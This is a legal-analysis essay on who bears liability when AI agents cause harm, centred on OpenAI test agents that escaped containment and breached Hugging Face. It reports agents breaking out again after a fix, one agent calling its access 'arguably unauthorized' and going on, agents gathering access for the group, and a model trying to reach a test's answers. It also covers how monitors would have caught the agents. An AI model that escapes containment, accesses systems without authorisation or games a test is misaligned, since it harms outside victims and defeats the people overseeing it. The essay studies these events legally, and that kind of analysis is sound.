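The entry for 27 June is probably the most damaging for OpenAI. Its staff had linked the unusual activity to the message board more than a week before the attack on Hugging Face began, but the leaders who handled the failure on 5 July did not know about the board.

Such gaps are common in large organisations, but they give a company only limited protection in court. American law generally attributes to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, even if they never tell their managers. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court also let a jury add together what different employees knew. The bank had failed to report large cash withdrawals, and it could not escape conviction by showing that no single employee knew all the relevant facts. Courts have been more reluctant to combine employees'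 knowledge to prove specific intent. In a negligence case, the claimant could instead argue that a careful company would have made sure the news reached its leaders. OpenAI has accepted that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

### Rogue agents or poor containment?

OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented when it first disclosed its role, and described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. In August, it called the events a "warning shot" and stressed that no human had directed the agents' actions.

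Critics see the incident as a more ordinary failure. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, quote the view that it was "a case of human hubris, not rogue AI", because people had decided to disable the safeguards. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who thought OpenAI's announcement was mainly publicity and only secondarily an admission.

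These descriptions are compatible. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI did not contain them. The critics' best evidence comes from OpenAI. When the company repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases. OpenAI also estimated that its monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may overstate how well the monitors would have worked, because it is for the system OpenAI was running in late August, after it had used what it learned from the incident to improve some of its monitoring.

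OpenAI's account is more persuasive about the early events than the later ones. Even the maker of the shared service didn't know about its flaws, and in May few people would have expected agents to build a message board. But by 7 July, OpenAI knew that agents in this test had taken control of the service. It fixed the flaw they had used and restarted the test, and within a day the agents had found another way out. The restart seems better described as poor containment, because the test was meant to measure how well the models could find flaws.

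### Computer crime and intent

If a person had done what the agents did, it would plainly have been a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. But the CFAA applies to people who act intentionally or knowingly, and OpenAI apparently didn't intend to enter Hugging Face's systems.

Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), a law firm advisory, considers three situations. A user who tells an agent to hack somebody is guilty, just as if they had used any other tool. A user who gives a vague goal to an agent with known hacking skills may be guilty if the break-in was so predictable that deploying the agent amounted to knowing participation. When an agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator could have foreseen, criminal intent is hard to prove. Ignored warnings or disabled safety controls could change that conclusion, and a prosecutor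 could point to examples of both at OpenAI.

A prosecutor could also rely on wilful blindness, which lets courts treat someone who avoids learning a fact as if they knew it. In the patent case *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a deep fryer and asked a lawyer to check for patent infringement without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court required a defendant to believe that a fact was highly probable and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it; recklessness is not enough. Leaving a monitor switched off would meet this standard only if somebody did it to avoid finding out, and nothing OpenAI has published suggests that.

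Cohen and colleagues see a more promising route in a part of the CFAA that mentions recklessness. They argue that running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards disabled and some connection to outside networks could be reckless. But this provision covers someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and then recklessly causes damage, so recklessness is enough for the damage but not for the access.

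The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite do not resolve the problem of intent. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), a court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread across a network and did far more damage than he intended, but he had written it to enter other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a remote software update allegedly damaged cars, but the manufacturer had meant to send it. OpenAI, however, meant its agents to stay inside a closed environment. A court could find that OpenAI intended the access only by treating the agents' aims as the company's, which is roughly what Ayres and Balkin's presumption would do.

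Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. However, as Alston & Bird point out, the order does not extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and no court has yet decided a criminal case about autonomous hacking.

Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but they have to prove a violation, which again raises the question of intent. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon complained that Perplexity's AI browser was entering its customers' accounts to shop for them. The customers had agreed to this, but Amazon had told Perplexity to stop. A court granted a preliminary injunction because Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims, though the order is on hold during an appeal. The judge applied the existing law to an agent without difficulty. But Perplexity had built its browser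 to enter these accounts and Amazon had explicitly warned it, so its knowledge was much easier to show than OpenAI's.

British law has a similar limit. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) explains that the basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act requires an intention to gain unauthorised access. It suggests that Parliament may have left a gap for people who carelessly or recklessly release dangerous systems. The Act also makes it an offence to impair a computer recklessly, but only if the offender knows that the act is unauthorised. Mishcon de Reya also expects that the next company in OpenAI's position will find it harder to plead ignorance.

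Making it a crime to carelessly release a hacking agent would avoid these problems of proof. But it would also let the state punish people for mistakes, and researchers who test dangerous models might be the first to stop their work, so civil law seems the better place to begin.

### Negligence

A negligence claim does not require intent, and Hugging Face would have a fairly strong case that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI had a good purpose for reducing the models' own safeguards, but doing so was a reason to strengthen the barriers and monitoring around the models. It already had monitors that could read the agents' reasoning, and using them on this test would have been a small burden compared with the possible harm. OpenAI could also have limited the running time or given agents an acceptable way to report that a task was impossible.

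Causation looks unusually easy to prove, because OpenAI has published an estimate of what the monitors would have caught. In California, claimants generally cannot use later repairs, such as the long list of improvements OpenAI announced in August, to prove earlier carelessness. The rule exists so that companies aren't afraid to make repairs, and it doesn't stop claimants from using the facts in the timeline.

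The main obstacle for Hugging Face is that negligence law rarely compensates purely financial loss, and most of the company's losses were presumably spending on investigation, repairs and staff time. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's supreme court rejected claims by businesses that lost customers when a huge gas leak forced nearby residents to leave. Hugging Face could answer that the agents interfered directly with its servers, whereas the leak drove away the businesses' customers. OpenAI was also a Hugging Face customer, and their contract might support a claim for breach, which can cover purely financial loss.

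The clinic's spoiled vaccines do not raise this problem, but nobody had published a timeline of what the software firm knew.

### Answering for an agent as for an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them carefully. If the same rule applied to AI agents, the clinic would only have to show that the agent acted wrongfully in the course of its work, not what tests the property company should have run.

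Vicarious liability does not currently apply to software. The third *Restatement of Agency* (2006) treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, even if the program malfunctions in a way nobody expected. Courts would therefore have to extend the doctrine to software, as Lior wants.

Courts would then have to decide when an agent is still doing its job. *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968) is a helpful precedent. A drunk sailor returning to his Coast Guard ship, which was in a floating drydock in Brooklyn, turned the wheels that opened the dock's valves. The dock flooded and the ship slid off its supports. The sailor's act did not serve the Coast Guard, but the court held the government liable because damage by sailors going to and from their ship was a characteristic risk of its activity. By the same reasoning, a company should be liable if an agent it puts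 in charge of switches turns off the wrong one, or if agents it sets to practise hacking break into a stranger's system.

Under *Bushey*, OpenAI's lawyers would probably fail if they argued that the agents had abandoned their assigned tasks. An employer is usually not liable for a "frolic", in which an employee goes off on business of their own. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their tasks and began to collect access and information for the group. One wrote that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work. But an agent has no private business, and most of what these agents did still served the score that OpenAI had set them to pursue.

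When several companies are involved, a court also has to decide which of them is the employer. In *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority had hired out a crane and its driver to stevedores, and the driver carelessly injured a man. The House of Lords held the harbour authority liable because the stevedores could tell the driver which goods to move, but not how to work the crane.

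The property company likewise told its agent what to achieve, and the agent's methods came from training. By this comparison, the software firm or the developer would be the employer, at least if it ran the model on its own servers and could correct how it worked. The developer of an open-weight model has no such power, so the employer would then be whoever modified or deployed the model. The property company also chose the agent's permissions, which has no close equivalent in the crane case, so a court might reasonably conclude that the agent had two employers.

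Vicarious liability works best for conduct that would obviously be wrong if a person did it. During the attack, one agent wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" and continued, while others refused to take part. OpenAI would find it difficult to argue that an employee who wrote this and continued had done nothing wrong. Ramakrishnan notes that vicarious liability is harder to apply when the agent was merely clumsy. The clinic would probably succeed, because the agent in its case knowingly got past a lock, or at least did what a person could hardly have done unknowingly.

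### California bars one defence

California has taken a smaller step with Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), in force since 1 January 2026. Under Public.Law's text of *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule would cover the developer, the software firm, the property company and probably the building manager.

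The legislature was acting mostly as a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no example of a defendant who had succeeded with such an argument, but it described one attempt. A chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a discount after flying to his grandmother's funeral. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

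Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. The legislature amended the bill in September 2025, and the final text expressly allows other defences, evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was at fault. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

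AB 316 is narrow. A claimant still has to prove every element of the case. The law bars the software firm from telling a jury that the agent acted on its own, but the firm can still argue, with much the same evidence, that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. AB 316 might therefore make no difference to the result in a case about a truly unforeseeable capability.

AB 316 should matter more when the risk was foreseeable but the agent made the last decision. Courts sometimes excuse a careless defendant because another person's free and deliberate act came between the carelessness and the harm. For example, someone who leaves a ladder outside may escape liability if a burglar uses it. AB 316 prevents a company from making that argument about its own agent. The agent's decision to get past the lock would count as a consequence of what the companies did, and the jury would then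 decide whether they had been careful.

Some gaps remain:

- The switch's manufacturer did not develop, modify or use the AI, so it can still say that the agent acted autonomously.
- The law allows evidence about the fault of any other "person or entity". This presumably means that the software firm can blame the property company but can't ask a jury to assign part of the fault to the model.
- AB 316 concerns civil cases, so it does not help a prosecutor prove intent.
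- It bars a defence without creating a duty, so it would not by itself solve Hugging Face's problem with financial losses.

### LASST v. OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit law group whose own computers were not broken into, filed the first lawsuit over the intrusion, suing OpenAI in a California state court. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST wants an injunction to stop OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorised access to computers and from engaging in unfair business practices.

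LASST sued under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a claimant challenge a business practice for violating another law. Private claimants must have lost money or property. LASST was not hacked, but it says that the incident forced it to divert work and resources. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023).

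The other law OpenAI allegedly violated is California's computer-crime statute. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems, or caused the access, without permission, and that its staff either knew or were wilfully blind. The suit also alleges that the company knew its agents were out of control and failed to rein them in, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI calls the suit meritless, according to Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026).

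LASST relies on AB 316 to prevent OpenAI from blaming the agents, but that may not be enough. LASST must also prove knowledge, and AB 316 does not bar a defendant from denying that it knew something. LASST will probably need the late-May observation and the alert of 27 June to show knowledge. OpenAI can reply that those events concerned messages and internet access, and that knowing about them is different from knowing that agents would enter another company's systems. If the court accepts that distinction, LASST's claim that OpenAI's practices were unfair will become more important, because it does not require proof of a computer crime.

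No court appears to have ruled on these claims as of early December 2026. Even if LASST won everything it asked for, the case would establish little about compensation, because it is asking for an injunction.

### Other complaints and disclosures

Four other non-profits filed a much broader case on 12 November. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. LASST's founder is one of the lawyers. The complaint starts with the Hugging Face incident and alleges that other agents tried to hack a university's digital library, entered an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the claimants want a judge to freeze development of the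 most advanced models. They call several practices unlawful, including the development of artificial general intelligence. As of the day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

The November complaint seems considerably weaker than LASST's case as a way to assign responsibility. LASST points to one incident and a particular set of decisions, and a judge could order OpenAI to change how it tests models. In the November case, a judge would have to decide whether an entire industry should continue its main line of research, and courts rarely accept that sort of task when a legislature could do it.

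In early August, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling the company to preserve everything related to the intrusion. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that Iowa's attorney general led the group. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* adds that they wanted OpenAI to protect employees who report misconduct and to stop this kind of testing until it could show that the testing was safe. They alleged that OpenAI may have violated consumer-protection and privacy laws. The announcement also says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, although the company had only used it internally. Laws that protect consumers from unsafe products may fit badly with a model that had no consumers.

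Hugging Face is the obvious claimant, but it is not a party to either lawsuit. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources to build cyber defences and for details of the attack that others in the industry could study. Asking rather than suing may have been sensible, because a negligence claim would have faced the problem of financial loss and a lawsuit would have taken years. But a private arrangement does not produce a ruling from which other victims could learn their rights.

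Anthropic soon made a similar disclosure. After OpenAI's announcement, it reviewed the records of its own security tests and found that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Cohen and colleagues report that Anthropic blamed a configuration error, which had left some test environments connected to the internet although the models' instructions said they had no access to it. In one respect this would be an easier negligence case than OpenAI's, because a company can check whether a test environment is connected to the internet without predicting how its models will behave. But two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions, so they could not have sued if Anthropic had not reviewed its records.

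## Should advanced AI carry strict liability, as hazardous activities do?

Hugging Face would have an easier case if the law treated tests of hacking agents as it treats blasting with dynamite. A company that blasts must pay for damage from flying rock however careful it was. Under the same rule for AI tests, nobody would have to work out which monitor the testing company should have switched on or what its staff told their managers. Some legal scholars want this rule for the most advanced AI. It might also help the clinic if every company took reasonable care and the agent still got past the lock, a situation in which negligence law cannot help.

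### From a flooded mine to dynamite

In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), the owners of an English mill hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir. The owners did not know that disused mine shafts, filled with soil, lay beneath it. The water broke through the shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The House of Lords held the mill owners liable, adopting Mr Justice Blackburn's rule from the court below that anyone who brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in "at his peril".

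Under the judgments reprinted in Open Casebook's *Strict Liability (For Animals and Abnormally Dangerous Activities)*, the owner's care was irrelevant, but the owner's knowledge still mattered. Blackburn was concerned with things that the owner "knows will be mischievous" if they reach a neighbour's property. The House of Lords made this limit explicit in *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994). It held that a tannery was not liable for solvent that had seeped into a borehole over a mile away, because nobody at the tannery could have foreseen that small spills would contaminate the water.

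American courts were slow to accept the rule. In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), a steam boiler exploded at a New York paper mill and flew through a neighbour's buildings. The court refused to hold the mill's managers liable without fault. It distinguished an earlier case in which a canal company had to pay for blasting rock onto a house, although nobody had proved carelessness. Blasting throws rock even when everything goes to plan, whereas a boiler explodes only when something has gone wrong, which is also how most AI accidents happen.

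The second *Restatement of Torts* lists six factors that help a court decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous:

- a high degree of risk to people, land or belongings
- a likelihood that the harm will be great
- a risk that reasonable care cannot eliminate
- how uncommon the activity is
- how unsuitable the place is
- how far the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community

A court does not have to find all six, but one is usually not enough. The third *Restatement* replaces them with two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Blasting meets both conditions. Even then, liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous, which is why the blasting company in Washington state did not have to pay for the mink.

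*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) shows how easily a strict liability claim can fail. A tank car leaked acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, in a rail yard near Chicago. The railway spent almost a million dollars on the clean-up and sued the manufacturer that had shipped the chemical. Judge Posner held that strict liability did not apply. He reasoned that acrylonitrile does not corrode steel, so somebody must have failed to maintain or inspect the car. Since care would have prevented the accident, negligence law could deal with it.

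Posner also wrote that abnormal danger is "a property not of substances, but of activities". A court that followed him would ask whether a particular thing that a company does with a model is abnormally dangerous, not whether the model itself is.

### Do the tests fit AI?

| Activity | Does a serious risk remain after reasonable care? | Is it in common use? | Is the likely harm physical? |
|---|---|---|---|
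| Training a very capable model | Unclear; low if the model stays confined | No | Only if the model gets out or someone uses it |
| Testing hacking agents with reduced safeguards | Disputed | No | Mostly not |
| Publishing the model's weights | Probably, since nobody can recall them | Increasingly | Depends on the users |
| Letting an agent run an office block | Probably not, if it may touch only approved switches | Perhaps soon | Yes |

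OpenAI's tests in July 2026 are the closest parallel to *Rylands*. The company collected something it knew would be harmful if it escaped, and kept it in an enclosure with undiscovered weaknesses. Eight days after OpenAI disclosed its role, Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, called for courts and state legislatures to extend strict liability to such cases. ("Ultrahazardous" is an older term for abnormally dangerous.) He argues that, by the developers' own account, models are getting better at hacking and their safeguards are imperfect, so some danger to digital infrastructure will remain whatever the developers do. He would hold liable both the company that hosts a model and the company that uses it.

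OpenAI's accident is weaker support for this than it seems. If switching on the company's existing monitors would have prevented the break-in, Posner's reasoning favors negligence. An escape from a test that a company had contained and monitored well would be much better evidence. Porcaro mentions another incident, in which a model tried to break into the UK AI Security Institute's test systems to find the answers to an impossible task. That suggests the problem is not unique to OpenAI, but an attempt does not show that good containment fails.

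The kind of harm is a bigger obstacle. Porcaro concedes that the doctrine has traditionally covered injuries and property damage rather than stolen data and financial loss. Under strict liability, Hugging Face would therefore have much the same trouble recovering its spending on investigation and repairs as it does in negligence. A court could extend the doctrine, most easily if a break-in had damaged machinery or hurt somebody.

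Whether advanced AI is in common use depends on the activity. People use AI everywhere, but few companies can train the most capable models. Training may still count as common use, because the third *Restatement* counts electricity even though a single company may supply the whole town. A developer could say that its models have become just as pervasive. Henson (2024) replies in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* that the public cannot have accepted the risks of something it doesn't notice. She cites a survey in which only 30% of Americans recognised all six examples of AI in daily life.

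Ramakrishnan expects dangerous abilities to spread to many more developers, which would make it harder to call developing such models uncommon. That would be a poor reason to relax the rule, since a hundred companies making models that can attack a power grid are more dangerous than three. The economist and law professor Steven Shavell argues that limiting strict liability to uncommon activities is a mistake in general.

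The clinic would almost certainly lose under either *Restatement*. Using software to save electricity is not much like blasting, and a list of approved switches would have removed most of the risk.

### When nobody foresaw the ability

Strict liability under the third *Restatement* covers only foreseeable risks, even though it seems well suited to capabilities that nobody could have foreseen. A developer that had no reason to expect any serious danger would escape liability, as the tannery did.

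How much this matters depends on what a developer has to foresee. netwars' *The railway and the balloon* reports that Veronica Paternolli and Ryan Calo asked at a 2026 conference whether AI is more like a train or a hot-air balloon. American law made balloonists strictly liable because nobody could steer a balloon. Railways caused far more upheaval but were predictable, so they were liable only for negligence. In the leading balloon case, *Guille v. Swan* (1822), a balloonist landed in a New York vegetable garden, and a crowd running to help him trampled the plants. He was liable because he knew he would land somewhere he had not chosen, even though he could not have predicted which garden it would be.

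A developer that releases an agent with powerful hacking skills is in a similar position, since it knows it can't fully control what the agent will do with them. The comparison is weaker for the firm that trained its model on repair tickets, because that firm may not have known its model was any more dangerous than a repair manual.

Henson would change the test so that unpredictability counts against the defendant. She would drop the factors about common use and place, and add one for activities whose harms can't be foreseen even with reasonable care. A court that found this factor present might not need to consider the others.

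Her example is an imaginary program that learns to find bone cancer from scans. Nobody tells it the patients' race, but it learns to detect race from the images and then misdiagnoses Black patients more often. In a 2022 study, real models recognised patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other images, and the researchers could not explain how. The makers of such a program could argue under the third *Restatement* that they could not have foreseen the danger, but under Henson's test its unforeseeability would help to make them liable.

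Counting the possibility of unforeseeable harm as a reason for strict liability would cover harms that negligence law misses, but it goes too far if a court can rely on that factor alone. Almost any new product may cause some harm that its maker could not have foreseen. A treadmill with an unforeseeable software fault would then carry the same liability as dynamite. The court should at least have to find that the activity also posed a serious risk.

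Henson also applies the existing six factors to a program that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. It predicted what patients would cost rather than how ill they were, so it passed over many Black patients, on whom the health system had historically spent less. She finds that three of the six factors support strict liability, including the one about reasonable care. But when researchers and the manufacturer changed what the program predicted, the measured bias fell by 84%, which suggests that reasonable care works fairly well here. Henson estimates very roughly that the remaining bias could harm almost four million Black patients, but she wrongly assumes that 16% of the original bias means harm to 16% of Black patients.

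### Why make a careful company pay?

Strict liability would spare courts much of the argument about what reasonable care meant for a technology that changes every few months. The victim would still have to prove causation, and the parties could spend years disputing whether the activity was abnormally dangerous. But courts would have to settle that question only once for each kind of activity, whereas they have to examine care in every case.

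There is also an argument from fairness. *Just Strict Liability* holds that people owe one another a kind of attention that only humans can give. On this view, someone who hands a task to a thing that can't perceive a situation as a human would has failed the people around him, even if handing it over was reasonable, and should compensate anyone it hurts. This explains why a victim might feel wronged by a company that followed every safety procedure, but not where liability should end, since the same reasoning applies to devices as simple as a thermostat.

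The best-known economic argument for strict liability, developed by Shavell, concerns how often people do risky things. Negligence law makes people take care when they do them, but courts rarely consider whether they should have done them at all. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a truck driver who takes a much longer route to the shops because it is prettier. If he drives well but still hits somebody, hardly any court would let a jury find him negligent for choosing that route. Under strict liability, he would take the longer route only if he valued the view more than the extra risk he imposed on others.

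The same could happen with AI tests. Suppose each test of a hacking agent carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $50 million of damage, even with good precautions. The expected damage is $5,000 per test. If the next test is worth only $3,000 to the company, the company should not run it. Under negligence law, it probably will anyway, because it expects to pay nothing as long as it takes the usual precautions.

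Gabriel Weil, a law professor and the most persistent advocate of strict liability for advanced AI, uses this argument in a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses. Weil argues that negligence cases focus on whether the defendant should have taken some extra precaution, and that a court can't identify one if a model causes harm through behaviour that current science can't predict or prevent.

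Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court accepted that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground, Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. Ramakrishnan has found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. The developers all say that they took reasonable precautions.

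He is right about releases that leave a large, known risk. A jury could well punish a developer that said "we couldn't make it safe, so we released it anyway." But Weil's argument still holds for small decisions that add up, such as whether to run an eight-hundredth test. A jury is unlikely to find that a developer acted unreasonably by stopping after 799.

### When the damage exceeds the company's worth

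The threat of damages loses force once the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. US regulators have valued a life at about $8.7 million when weighing safety rules, which would put the loss at $8.7 trillion. The developer would go bankrupt long before paying that much, so it would have no financial reason to care whether one million people died or two million.

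The same problem arises on a smaller scale. Suppose a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $100 billion loss, which makes the expected loss $100 million. A developer worth $20 billion can lose no more than that, so it expects to pay only $20 million. Victims bear the other $80 million of expected harm.

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability can make such a company less careful than negligence would. Suppose a $15 million precaution would halve the chance of the disaster. It is worthwhile because it would prevent $50 million of expected harm.

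| Rule | Expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with it | Is it worth buying for the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, if the developer could pay in full | $100 million | $65 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, for a developer worth $20 billion | $20 million | $25 million | No |
| Negligence, for a developer worth $20 billion | $20 million | $15 million | Yes |

Under strict liability, the precaution saves the developer only $10 million, because even a careful developer must pay for a disaster, but under negligence it removes the developer's liability altogether. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers would find it easier to argue inside the company for safety measures that offered some protection in court.

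This argument is good where a court can tell which precautions were reasonable. It is much weaker for an unplanned capability, because a developer won't spend $15 million to avoid a finding of carelessness it doesn't expect any court to make. Negligence also fails if the precaution costs $30 million, because the developer would rather risk losing everything than pay for it, even though the precaution would still be worthwhile for society.

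#### Weil's punitive damages

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, combines strict liability with punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation, normally to punish malice or reckless indifference. Weil would use them to make developers pay for the risk of disasters too large for them to compensate. Since a court could not collect after such a disaster, it would collect after smaller accidents that reveal the same danger.

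In the example, the developer has no reason to care about $80 million of the expected loss. Suppose the same release also has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a lesser accident with $10 million of damage. If a court would add $4 billion in punitive damages after the lesser accident, an amount the developer can afford to pay, the developer's expected liability rises by that $80 million.

Weil acknowledges that this works only for the kinds of disaster that smaller, more likely accidents tend to precede. If the smaller accident had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, the award would have to be $800 billion, and the developer would be insolvent again. If a model behaved well until it did something catastrophic, a court would have no earlier case in which to make the award.

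A developer might also prevent the small accidents without making a disaster much less likely, for instance by training an agent not to break into the systems of companies that would notice and sue. Weil calls it really important for the damages formula to give heavy weight to how closely the two risks move together. Punitive damages would be available only where the cheapest way to prevent more of the small accidents would also tend to prevent a disaster.

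That would be hard to apply, because a jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has not happened and how much a particular precaution would have reduced that chance. Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, says that good quantitative models of catastrophic AI risk do not exist. Such a large award might also be unconstitutional. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, and $4 billion is 400 times the $10 million in the example. Courts might make an exception for a new purpose, but a developer would have good reason to expect that they wouldn't.

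Some of Weil's proposals would need legislation, such as paying part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund. He also wants legislators to announce the new rules before the first case that needs them. This seems essential, because a company can't respond to a penalty it learns about only in court.

### Who receives the benefits?

Ramakrishnan mainly objects that strict liability would make developers pay for all the harm their models cause, although most of the benefit goes to other people. Suppose people ask a model a million questions about safe doses of medicine. Each answer is worth $1 to the user and earns the developer 5 cents. A few people misuse the answers, causing $200,000 of harm. Society is still $800,000 better off. But if the developer has to pay for the harm, it loses $150,000, so it will train the model to refuse such questions.

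An English court addressed this objection in *Powell v Fall* (1880), after sparks from a steam engine on a road set fire to a haystack. The court said that if an engine does not earn enough to pay for the damage it does, the public is better off without it. That reasoning is persuasive if the engine's owner receives nearly all of the benefit, but not for vaccines, which also protect people who never buy them. Ramakrishnan thinks liability has probably driven some vaccine manufacturers out of the market.

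In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil answers that governments should reward the wider benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not solve the problem. A developer that receives $10 million a year for useful work would still save $150,000 by refusing to answer medical questions. The government would have to subsidise particular kinds of answers, and nobody is likely to set up or run such a scheme well.

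Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument about information and about tools that people misuse. It would be absurd to impose strict liability for a model that teaches programming to someone who later becomes a thief. His objection is much weaker when an agent does something harmful that its user never wanted. Preventing an agent from getting past the lock on a clinic's power supply would sacrifice hardly any wider benefits. Making the developer pay for such harms might also discourage it from offering useful agents, but customers pay for agents, so the developer could pass on at least part of the cost.

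### Where would the line go?

A narrower rule might impose strict liability only for abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could apply it. He compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself with one that finds weaknesses in sophisticated code and one that finds them only in simple code. No clear line separates these abilities. The law treats the first as worse because it is more likely to cause serious harm, and a court applying negligence law would weigh that risk directly. American courts have also generally refused to apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them.

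Another problem with a line based on capabilities is that nobody can tell which side a model falls on until somebody discovers what it can do, so the line doesn't work for unplanned capabilities. A line based on conduct would be more useful. For example, a company knows when it is running hacking agents with their refusals removed, whatever the agents turn out to be capable of.

In *Rethinking Robot Liability*, Henderson (2026) rejects strict liability for AI as a category. He points out that an AI treadmill does not pose the same risk as an AI demolition robot, and that no theory of tort law explains why a victim should have a better claim because a machine contained AI. He would prefer legislation written for the specific field where AI could cause a catastrophe. His objection defeats a rule for all AI, but not a rule for a few dangerous activities that happen to involve it. A company that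 carries out demolition with explosives is already strictly liable, and it should remain so if a robot sets them off.

Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, offers a more practical test for liability without fault, based on what risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. AI financial advice fails the test because its remaining risk is a market crash, which hits all customers at once and is beyond the adviser's control. The clinic's loss would fit the test fairly well, since such accidents are probably scattered and the companies involved can make them rarer. A worldwide attack by copies of one model would be more like the crash. Logue's test would therefore support strict liability for many ordinary accidents, while Weil wants it most for disasters.

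Since the *Jand'heur* decision of 1930, French courts have held whoever has the use, direction and control of a thing liable for the damage it does, without requiring proof of fault or asking whether the activity was abnormally dangerous. The clinic could rely on this rule against the property company, which controlled the switches. A claim against the developer would be harder, because lawyers dispute whether the rule covers intangible things such as software.

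### Small and open developers

Strict liability could drive small developers out of ordinary, useful work while doing little about the worst risks they create. A company worth $5 million that creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster expects to pay $5,000, so the rule gives it almost no reason to prevent the disaster. But a single $6 million accident would bankrupt it, while a large competitor could easily absorb the loss. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, disputes Kevin Frazier's argument that liability rules that differ from state to state would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers.

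A developer that publishes its model's weights could also be liable for every later use, yet unable to stop dangerous uses or charge more for them. Ramakrishnan expects publication to become easier to justify as powerful models spread, because attackers will have similar tools anyway and defenders will benefit from having their own. A court can consider this when deciding negligence. Under strict liability, a developer that published a defensive tool would pay for every attack made with it, however good its reasons for publishing.

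Ball would prefer that AI systems negotiate contracts dividing the risk between developers and their business customers. In return, developers would be immune from tort claims. Hyperdimensional says that such contracts could also provide for bystanders. But the clinic would have no part in the negotiations, and two companies dividing a risk between themselves have little reason to be generous to a third party.

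### What courts and legislatures may do

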